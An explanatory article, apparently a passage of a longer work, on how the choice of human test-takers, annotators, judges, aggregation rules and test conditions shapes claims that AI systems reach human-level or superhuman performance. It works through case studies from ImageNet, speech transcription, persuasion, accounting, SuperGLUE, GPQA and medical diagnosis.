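# How variation among human raters affects claims of human-level and superhuman AI

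## What a claim of human-level performance compares

A claim of human-level performance is a claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task as well as people do. Researchers also call this human parity, and they call a system superhuman when it does better than people. Both kinds of claim compare the system's score on a test with a human baseline, the score researchers obtained from people who did the same task. People's results differ, sometimes by far more than the gap between the system and the baseline, so the baseline depends on which people took the test and how the researchers combined their results.

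Readers tend to take claims of human-level performance as forecasts. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that the purpose of evaluation is to make such forecasts, since anyone who declares a system fit for a purpose is predicting how it will perform in use. Much of this prediction relies on comparisons with people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that these comparisons bear on which human tasks AI can automate and give policymakers and the public a sense of the risks. Researchers use them to track progress and to notice when a test has become too easy.

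A bad human baseline can mislead safety decisions in either direction. If the people tested were weak at the task, a hospital may hand work to a system that does it worse than the hospital's own staff. If they were top specialists, a developer may conclude that a model falls short of "expert" ability in hazardous chemistry and release it with light safeguards, even though the model is better at the subject than nearly everyone who might misuse it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety evaluations, therefore recommends reporting how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them and how long they had to finish.

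### The parts of the comparison

A claim of human-level performance compares an AI system's score with a human baseline on a set of test items, such as questions to answer, images to describe or programs to repair. An answer key lists the answers that count as correct, and the AI score is usually the share of items on which the system's answer matches the key. The human sample is the group of people who took the test, and it stands in for a larger reference population, such as all adults or practising physicians. An aggregation rule turns the sample's scores into one baseline, for instance by taking the mean or the highest score. The margin is the AI score minus that baseline.

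Any of these can change the margin while the system stays the same. Burden imagines a chess program that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur. Whether it counts as good at chess depends on which games the evaluator includes, and an average over all of them hides the strange pattern of its defeats. The AI score also varies because current systems can answer the same question differently on different tries. Test conditions matter too, and Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, ask that people and systems get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools.

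The reference population is harder to settle, even among researchers at one company. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Romero and colleagues propose the whole world's population. The same system could rank near the middle of one of these groups and near the top of another.

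Published reports often leave most of this out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmark reports for systems that answer questions about images (a benchmark is a standard test with a fixed scoring method). Of the 49 that report a human baseline, only one states a time limit for the people, and only one states their screen resolution. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if the benchmark's makers explain how they measured human performance. A number without an explanation earns two thirds of the marks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, treats a sound human comparator as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a claim, because the model tested may have been old or badly configured.

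### Five people and one AI system

Suppose five people take a test of 100 yes-or-no questions and score 40, 55, 60, 75 and 90. Their mean score is 64, and their median, the score of the middle person, is 60. An AI system takes the same test and scores 78.

| Human baseline | Value | Margin of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 64 | +14 |
| Median | 60 | +18 |
| Best person | 90 | −12 |
| Majority vote of the five | between 40 and 100 | between +38 and −22 |

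The last row shows the score of a majority vote, which takes the answer that at least three of the five people gave to each question and scores those answers as if one person had given them. This score depends on which questions each person got right, so the five totals do not determine it. If all five people know the same 40 answers, and exactly two of them are right on each of the other 60 questions, the vote scores 40. If the same 320 correct answers are spread so that at least three people are right on every question, which takes only 300 of them, the vote scores 100. If each person's mistakes are independent of everyone else's, the expected score is about 76, slightly below the AI system's 78. The individual totals are therefore not enough to tell whether the AI system beats the majority vote.

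"Superhuman" is an unhelpful word for this result. The AI system is better than the average person in the sample and better than four out of five people in it, but not better than the best. A system can also beat the mean without beating most people. If five people score 20, 30, 80, 80 and 90, their mean is 60, so an AI system that scores 70 beats the mean but loses to three of the five.

Writers use "superhuman" for different comparisons. The newsletter One Useful Thing calls AI superhuman at some complex jobs, meaning better than most humans. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, the "Competent" level starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, the "Expert" level starts at the 90th, and "Superhuman" requires a system to exceed all humans. Burden complains that the term is vague and could mean better than the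 average person, the average expert, any human or all of humanity. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concluded that claims of superhuman performance by the language systems of its day were not yet grounded, but also that the evidence could not establish human superiority.

A score of 97 would have been less fragile, because the AI system would then have beaten the mean, the median and all five people. Only a vote among the five could have scored higher, and only if their mistakes overlapped unusually little. It would still be unclear whether the best of these five comes close to the best people in the world. Burnell and colleagues note that it is hard to put an error range on the maximum of a sample. They prefer to ask whether a system reaches the 99th percentile, and they would still want further scrutiny of one that does, because no practical sample captures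 everything people can do.

### Test-takers, annotators and judges

The five people above are test-takers who do the task to provide a baseline. Differences among them spread out the human scores but do not change the AI score.

Unlike test-takers, annotators provide the labels from which researchers build the answer key, so disagreement among annotators can shift both the AI score and the human scores. Suppose the annotators in the example split three to two on ten of the 100 questions, and the key follows the majority. If one annotator in the majority changed their label on each of those questions, the key would reverse on all ten. If the AI system got those questions wrong and the best test-taker got them right, the AI score would rise from 78 to 88 and the person's would fall from 90 to 80. The system would then outscore everyone in the sample, though neither it nor any test-taker had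 changed an answer.

Many kinds of work have no answer key. Nobody can list in advance every acceptable summary of a medical record, so evaluators ask judges to score finished outputs or to choose between two of them. The result can then depend on who the judges are. Suppose five judges compare an AI system's summary with a physician's. Three value brevity and prefer the AI system's, while two value caution and prefer the physician's, so the AI system wins. If one of the three were replaced by a judge who values caution, the AI system would lose. The result can also depend on which physician is chosen, since a different one might have written a better summary. Some evaluators use an AI model as the judge, which holds one set of preferences constant but doesn't show that people share them.

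The same person can fill more than one of these roles, which can bias the comparison. Someone who helped write the answer key and then takes the test has an advantage over every other test-taker and the system.

### Measuring how far raters agree

A rater is anyone in one of these roles. Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same answer to the same item, and its simplest measure is the percentage of matching answers. Artstein and Poesio show in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* why this percentage can mislead. In their example, two annotators sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information.

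| | A says "statement" | A says "request" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B says "statement" | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B says "request" | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, an observed agreement of 0.70. But they would agree on many utterances even if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. A says "statement" 30% of the time and B 40%, so both would say it by chance on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the utterances. Both would say "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The expected agreement is 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, takes the agreement that the raters reached beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached:

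κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The correction for chance has the largest effect when one label is rare. If two annotators each label 95% of utterances as statements, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero. The same effect occurs when only a few chatbot replies in a batch are harmful.

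There is no standard way to describe a kappa value in words. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, compare three verbal scales, and a kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on two of them and "poor" on the third. They also computed kappa for every possible two-by-two table of up to 68 observations, more than a million tables, and concluded that it performs poorly when most of the counts fall in one or two cells. Rare labels produce such tables, so a low kappa for a rare label may reflect real confusion or a quirk of the formula. It is safest to report the table as well.

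Cohen's original kappa also assumes two raters who label everything. Krippendorff's alpha drops both restrictions. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers give yes-or-no labels to ten items and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095, close to the chance level. Alpha can also penalize small disagreements less than large ones. In another example, four observers sort twelve items into five numbered categories, with some labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if every mismatch counts the same. If the numbers form a scale and each mismatch counts by the square of its distance, alpha is 0.849, because most of the disagreements are between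 neighbouring values.

Raters can agree closely on labels that are wrong. Artstein and Poesio remark that two witnesses who share a prejudice can agree on something false.

### Error, skill and difference of view

Raters can disagree because they make mistakes or because they differ in skill. Mistakes, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong button or a test-taker misreading a question, tend to cancel out as researchers add raters, but differences in skill do not. A cardiologist sees things in a heart trace that a first-year student misses, and the average of the two describes neither of them, so researchers have to say whose skill the baseline represents.

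Careful and competent people also disagree on some items, such as whether a joke insults someone, because the item is ambiguous or because they hold different views. This is usually called label variation. More annotators would measure the split more precisely but would not remove it, and scoring against a majority-vote answer key would count the minority's view as a mistake.

An agreement coefficient does not show which of these caused the disagreements. Artstein warns in a later chapter that one overall figure can mask differences between annotators, between easy and hard items and between kinds of data. In 20 of the 30 disagreements between the two dialogue annotators, A saw a request where B saw a statement, and in the other 10 it was the reverse. A may have a broader idea of what counts as a request, B may overlook indirect ones ("I was wondering about the trains"), and some of the 30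 may be slips. Kappa is 0.35 whatever the explanation. Showing both annotators the same utterances again a week later would help, since people often correct a slip but usually stand by a view. To separate a lack of skill from a difference of view, researchers need evidence from outside the panel, such as a recording of what the speaker went on to ask for, and for some items no such evidence exists.

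## Which people are tested

On most tests, the general public, paid online workers, junior professionals, specialists and champions would produce five different baselines, but researchers usually measure only one. Two well-known claims of human-level performance from the 2010s, one in image recognition and one in speech transcription, depended on which people took the test.

### One person's score on ImageNet

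ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Starting in 2010, researchers ran a yearly contest on part of it, in which programs had to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The winning program's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

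In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) gave the task to two people. The paper calls them annotators A1 and A2, although both were test-takers.

| | Practice images | Test images | Person's error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| A2 | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

A1 beat GoogLeNet by 1.7 percentage points, and A2 lost to it by 6.2. Practice probably explains much of the difference. Nearly half of A2's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list, a mistake that becomes rarer as people get to know the 1,000 categories, which include more than 120 breeds of dog. Russakovsky and colleagues found the task extremely hard for untrained people. The average person would probably have done worse than A1 and perhaps worse than A2, so GoogLeNet may well have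 been better than the average person in 2014.

A1's error rate of 5.1% became the standard human figure. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error of 4.94% and called it the first result to surpass human-level performance on the contest. The paper explains that the 5.1% came from one well-trained person and 1,500 images, and warns that the result does not make machine vision better than human vision in general. *Deep Image* (2015), from the Chinese company Baidu, refers simply to "human recognition performance of 5.1%". Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the contest paper who took the test as a doctoral student, writes on his website that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet".

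The Microsoft system's lead of 0.16 points amounts to two or three of A1's 1,500 images. The answer key was also too inaccurate for such a small gap to mean much. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the contest's public validation images and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect.

Five years after the Microsoft claim, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested five of its own authors, who had prepared far more thoroughly. They trained on 3,000 images, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a judge of dog competitions. Each person had one guess per image, and any label that correctly described something in the image counted as correct. This scoring differed from the earlier test's, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the 5.1%.

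The five people scored 91.9%, 94.7%, 95.7%, 96.2% and 97.3%, beating the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points. The best model of 2020 scored 95.5%, higher than two of the five. On a second set of photographs, which other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure, the same model dropped to 89.6% and scored below all five people, the lowest of whom got 91.1%. Three of the five had helped to write the answer key, but they stayed away from the images for six months before their training began. The person who scored highest on the original images had not seen the test images before.

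The Microsoft system of 2015 did much better than A2, barely better than A1, and worse than people who had spent months preparing. Shankar and colleagues think even these people could have improved with longer training.

### Two measurements of human transcribers

Speech researchers had a similar dispute soon afterwards. Their test set of recorded telephone calls had two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in a reference transcript. Researchers often quoted a human error rate of 4%, but its only source was a "personal communication".

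Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured the human error rate in transcribing phone calls. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week the team added the test calls to the batch without comment. One transcriber typed each recording and another corrected the result. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the team announced that it had reached human parity.

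Researchers at IBM thought the 5.9% looked high. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) ran a second measurement with the transcription company Appen. They chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and familiarised them with the conventions of the reference transcripts. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked their work.

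| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's transcription firm | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system (2016) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system (2017) | 5.5% | 10.3% |

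IBM's human baseline was the word error rate of its best transcriber after the transcripts had been checked, which was 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Neither company's system had reached parity by that standard. Saon and colleagues thought parity was within reach on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" on CallHome.

On Switchboard, the people and the systems had such similar error rates that a claim of parity depended on which transcriber was used and whether their work had been corrected. Before the senior transcriber's corrections, Microsoft's system made fewer errors than transcriber 1 and more than the other two. After the corrections, it made more errors than all three. IBM could have claimed parity for its own system, which had an error rate of 5.5%, by comparing it with the 5.7% average of its three transcribers before correction. On CallHome, even IBM's least accurate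 transcriber made fewer errors before correction than either system. Only the work of Microsoft's transcription firm supported a claim of parity there.

IBM's human test differed from Microsoft's in more than who did the transcribing. In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), two members of the Microsoft team, pointed out that Appen knew about the experiment and that its staff listened to the recordings some 12 to 18 times in all. IBM had also used the test results themselves to pick its best transcriber. Stolcke and Droppo suspected that much of the gap between the two firms' results on CallHome arose because Appen's transcribers could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's firm received short separate segments. IBM could have lowered the human error further by adding transcribers or letting them confer, and Stolcke and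 Droppo asked how much human effort should be allowed.

By August 2017, a new Microsoft system had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as the best human transcriber IBM had tested. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) concluded that human performance falls within a range that depends on how much effort people put in, and no longer treated it as one number.

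Both measurements were reasonable, but they suit different claims. Microsoft's is the better guide for a company deciding whether to replace its transcription firm, because it measures what such a firm delivered in an ordinary week. IBM's is closer to what skilled people can do when they try hard, which is what many readers would take "human parity" to mean.

### Persuaders from laypeople to champions

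Researchers can avoid much of this argument by testing several groups of people on the same task. Such a comparison was needed in research on persuasion. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues observe in *This House Debates AI* that most earlier evidence on AI persuasion came from single exchanges, weak human baselines or both.

The most thorough attempt so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026). It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered the experiments by filing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader and then rated the proposal again. The persuader was either a person or an AI system, and the researchers did not tell participants which.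 A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

The human persuaders came from several groups:

- laypeople from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies
- laypeople who had won through a four-round online persuasion tournament
- debaters from world championships, who had about five practice conversations each before the experiment
- the same kind of elite debater after coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments
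- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers

The researchers tried to help the experts perform at their best. Expert persuaders could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers also earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week early.

The AI systems were more persuasive than every human group. They moved participants' ratings 6.0 points further than the elite debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers, whose effect was 6.9 points relative to the control group. Coached debaters came closest, at 4.1 points behind the AI systems. The AI systems' average effect was 13.9 points, and no individual layperson, tournament winner or debater, coached or not, had a larger estimated effect.

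The human persuaders varied little compared with these gaps. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders' effects within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. A debater three standard deviations above average would gain about 2 points and still be about 4 points behind, so finding a slightly better debater would not have changed the result.

Coached debaters tied with one version of the AI, which the researchers had limited to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. It averaged 55 words a message and took 92 seconds to reply, compared with 294 words and under a second for the AI systems without those limits. Compared with the unrestricted AI, the restricted version was 4.2 points less persuasive and the coached debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive.

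The likely reason is the amount of information. Unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the average number of claims was closely associated with persuasive effect across people and AI systems. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The AI's advantage over the best human group therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time, with no sign that it also chooses better words. The tie is the more relevant result for judging whether AI understands people better than a champion debater does. The 4.1 points are more relevant to a political campaign deciding whom to put on its chat line, because a campaign would not slow its software down.

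The fourth experiment tested the AI against 18 canvassers at their own job, fundraising. Their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The effects had faded by September 2026, when 2,782 participants rated the proposals again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

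Testing several groups makes the claim stronger because each group answers an objection that another leaves open. If the AI had beaten only laypeople, a critic could say that they lacked talent or did not try. The tournament winners had shown talent but had little formal training. Debaters have that training, but they practise on judges and audiences and might be poor at changing a stranger's mind in private, which canvassers do for a living. Coaching addresses the complaint that the experts were new to the format. Comparing the AI only with champions would have been less convincing than it sounds, because nobody could have told whether champions were good at this task.

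A ladder of this kind is also useful when an AI system beats only the less skilled groups. A charity would have learned more from a result such as "better than laypeople, worse than canvassers" than from an average over all the persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention some groups they did not test, including experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians, any of whom might do better. All the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor could have an advantage. They also had to type each message during the conversation, without pasting in prepared text, which may have slowed them down.

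### Twelve accountants

A smaller study from October 2026 has a much wider spread of human scores. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), the company Mercor describes hiring 12 accountants to complete four tasks based on the monthly closing of a company's accounts. For each task, they had to find the right figures in a set of working files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

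The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

Mercor benefits commercially from the publicity a striking comparison brings, because it sells data and the services of human experts and publishes the accounting benchmark from which it took the tasks. Barton is open about several weaknesses, however. The task writers had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models and included traps that compounded, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. Barton adds that the tasks mostly tested careful searching and following instructions, at which AI is strongest, and left out colleagues, clients and knowledge of the company. Four tasks are also very few, and 12 people give only a rough estimate of how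 the average accountant performs.

Barton calls the participants junior accountants, which is also open to question, because all of them were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years of experience. Before the study, the people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The AI scored 100%, so even the best accountant could only have tied it. Its lead would be 70 points over the first estimate and 45 over the second, compared with 63 over the average that Mercor measured.

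That was not true about a year earlier. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and its successor GPT-5 later reached about 69%. A company reporting GPT-5's result could correctly have said that it was far better than the average accountant's, or that it was worse than the best attempt by an accountant.

### Inside and above the human range

When an AI system's score falls within the range of human scores, whether it counts as human-level depends on which people are tested. This was true of GoogLeNet, which scored between A1 and A2, of both companies' systems on Switchboard, and of GPT-5 among the accountants. When the score is above the whole human range, as with Claude Opus 5 on the accounting tasks and the unrestricted AI systems in the persuasion experiments, testing different people changes the margin but seldom the conclusion.

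Researchers who report a score within the range of human scores should therefore name the population in their claim and say why it is the relevant one. For a test of a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, the relevant population may be specialists. Researchers face the same choice when people judge finished work, such as when crowd workers or professional translators compare translations.

When a system scores above everyone tested, it matters whether someone outside the sample could do better. Nobody could on Mercor's four tasks, because the score was already the maximum, 100%. In persuasion, someone could, but they would have to be several points better than coached champions or have some advantage that a stranger in a text chat lacks. In 2015, the Microsoft team could compare its system only with A1 and A2, and the system beat both. Nobody had yet trained for ImageNet as hard as Shankar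 and colleagues later did.

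## What people were given: items, instructions, pay, time and tools

The same people can produce different baselines under different conditions. IBM's transcribers, for example, produced one baseline before a senior colleague corrected their work and a different one after. Researchers who collect a baseline decide which questions people answer, how much practice and pay they get, how long they have and what they may look up.

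### Human scores on SuperGLUE and SQuAD

Before chatbots became common, researchers tracked progress in language processing with SuperGLUE, a set of ten English tests from 2019, and SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia articles. By 2023, specialised systems had beaten the published human scores on six of the ten SuperGLUE tests and on both versions of SQuAD. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* audited how people had earned the human scores. The last column of the table below gives the best result among the five leading systems, so the system can differ from row to row.

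| SuperGLUE test | Human baseline | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (questions about a paragraph) | majority vote of 4, 166 items | not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (filling gaps about news stories) | crowd workers | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | majority vote of 5, 100 items | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB (what a speaker is committed to) | majority vote of 5, 100 items | $23.75 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
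| RTE (whether one sentence implies another) | majority vote of 5, 500 items | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| AX-g (pronouns and gender) | majority vote of 5, 100 items | $23.75 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | majority vote of 5, 100 items | $23.75 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | majority vote of 5, 100 items | $23.75 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| WiC (whether a word keeps its meaning) | average of 4 people, 300 items | not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
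| AX-b (mixed language problems) | majority vote of 5, 100 items | $23.75 | 76.6 | 72.9 |

On most of these tests, people answered a random subset of the questions and the systems answered all of them. On BoolQ, people answered 100 questions, or 3% of the test. A random subset doesn't favour either side, but one this small measures human accuracy only roughly. The systems' lead of 3.4 points on BoolQ amounts to three or four questions out of 100.

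The audit's claim that the conditions held people back and helped the systems is only partly true. For six of the tests, SuperGLUE gave crowd workers 30 practice examples per test, admitted only those who scored at or above the median, and took a majority vote of five workers on each question. A majority vote usually beats a typical individual, so the human score is closer to that of a committee drawn from the better half of the workers than to that of an ordinary person. The systems still beat that score on three of the six tests.

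Other conditions did put people at a disadvantage. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the test-takers were not dictionary experts and had no list of the word's senses. The systems could also learn accidental patterns from many training examples, which sometimes led them to the expected answer without good evidence. One BoolQ item asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the expected answer is "true", so a careful reader who answered "false" would be marked wrong.

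The audit also suggests that low pay may have reduced effort, and the figures give some support for this. The systems had their two largest leads on MultiRC, for which the pay was not stated, and on ReCoRD, where raters earned $3.60 an hour. On the six tests where raters earned $23.75 an hour, the systems won three and lost three. But nobody offered two groups different pay for the same test, so the pattern could equally come from differences between the tests.

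SQuAD 1.1, the first version of the dataset, measured human performance by collecting at least three people's answers to each question, treating one as the human attempt and using the others as the answer key. To count as an exact match, the attempt had to have the same wording as an answer in the key. Suppose "1648" and "in 1648" are equally good answers and half of all people choose each. With two answers in the key, a person who understands the passage perfectly has a one-in-four chance of matching neither, so scores 75% on such questions on average. With three answers in the key, the same person would average 87.5%.

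The advice about time also differed between the two versions of SQuAD. Workers on SQuAD 1.1 were advised to spend two minutes on five questions, or 24 seconds each, and earned $9 an hour. SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the passage does not answer, gave workers a minute per question, paid $10.50 an hour, and took a majority vote of nearly five answers on average. The best systems outscored people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. Both the questions and the conditions changed, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributed to the difference.

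### Keeping the questions that people solved

Researchers often test questions on people and drop those that many get wrong. This removes faulty questions, but it also raises the human score if the researchers calculate it from the same answers.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of simple tasks that leading AI models sometimes fail, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. Four people independently tried each of 315 questions at their own pace. They could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator, web search or AI, and the models had no tools either. The average person got 80.3% right. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved, then removed more in a quality check. On the remaining 136, the average score was 90.8%.

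Chance alone can produce much of such a rise. Suppose every person has an 80% chance of solving every question, so no question is harder than any other.

| People who solve the question | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.8⁴ = 41.0% | keep |
| 3 of 4 | 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 = 41.0% | keep |
| 2 or fewer | 18.1% | drop |

Half of the kept questions have a score of 100% and half have a score of 75%, so the average on them is 87.5%. The average is this high only because people happened to be lucky on the kept questions, which are no easier than the dropped ones. Four new people would score 80% on them.

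In the real test, all four people solved 159 of the 315 questions, and three of the four solved another 92. Their average on these 251 questions was already 90.8%, so the rise in the human score came entirely from the first filter. The later quality check removed 115 questions for ambiguity, faulty answers and similar problems, but it did not change the score.

Some of the 10.5-point rise was real, because the questions did differ in difficulty. If they had all been equally hard, about 129 would have had four correct answers, not 159. A beta-binomial model, which allows difficulty to vary from question to question, fits the reported counts well and predicts that four new people would score about 85% on the 251 kept questions. By that estimate, a little more than half of the rise was luck. Giving the final questions to new people would show how much of it was.

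The filter suited the researchers' aim of finding tasks that people can do easily, but it makes 90.8% a poor estimate of how people perform on puzzles of this kind. Selection also worked against the models, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several AI models got it wrong in at least one of four tries. However, most of the 18 models they later evaluated came out after data collection ended.

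The five best models still scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, above the human average even though the filter had inflated it. Correcting for the filter would widen the models' lead over the average person. The comparison is not exact, because people answered only the original version of each question, while the models also answered three variants.

The main result of *Humanity's First Exam* is a measure of consistency: how often a model would answer a question and its three variants correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models averaged 85.8%. The human score of 90.8% isn't comparable, because each person answered a question only once, so it doesn't show that people are more reliable. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time, though real people's mistakes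 are probably less random than that.

### Expert scores on GPQA Diamond

Expert baselines can rise in the same way. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard for outsiders even with a search engine. Two other specialists in the field and three skilled people from other fields tried each question. The specialists who tried the questions averaged about 65% correct on the 546 in the largest version.

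AI companies usually report scores on a smaller set called GPQA Diamond. Its 198 questions are, broadly, those that both specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Rein and colleagues also accepted some questions that a specialist had answered wrongly before recognising the mistake, so the specialists' score on Diamond is about 81% rather than the 100% that the stricter rule would have guaranteed. Selection probably also explains much of the outsiders' low score of about 22%, which is below the 25% they could expect from guessing among the four options.

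In September 2024, OpenAI reported that a new group of experts with doctorates, who had played no part in choosing the questions, scored about 70%. One would expect this result if the Diamond questions were somewhat easier for specialists than the full set and luck had raised the original score. But the new experts may also have been less skilled or less motivated than the first group, so the difference between the two groups' scores is not a clean measure of luck. OpenAI also had an interest in a low human score, because it was comparing the experts with its own model, o1.

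The model scored about 77%, which was higher than the new experts but lower than the original ones. Whether it was "better than experts with doctorates" therefore depended on whether the experts' answers had helped to select the questions. Leading models have since scored above 90%, higher than both groups of experts.

### Physicians with and without references

King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system was correct more than four times as often as a group of experienced physicians. When *Science* published the research in October 2026, Reuters gave the ratio as "more than twice" in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The system's accuracy was similar in both announcements, at about 85% in the first and 83% in the second, but the physicians had no reference materials in the first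 comparison and did have them in the second.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), describes the first comparison in detail. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. A physician or an AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with access to the full case supplies the findings. When the physician or system commits to a diagnosis, another model compares it with the published one. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors who debate each step.

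The human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They made 764 diagnoses across the 56 most recent cases, with an average accuracy of 19.9%. The best physician reached 41%. MAI-DxO scored 79.9% in a low-cost configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one.

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* objected that they also had no colleagues, specialists or textbooks to consult. Nori and colleagues gave three reasons for the restrictions. The published cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines display AI-written summaries, which might have contained hints. And the researchers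 wanted to measure the physicians' diagnostic ability without the help of AI tools.

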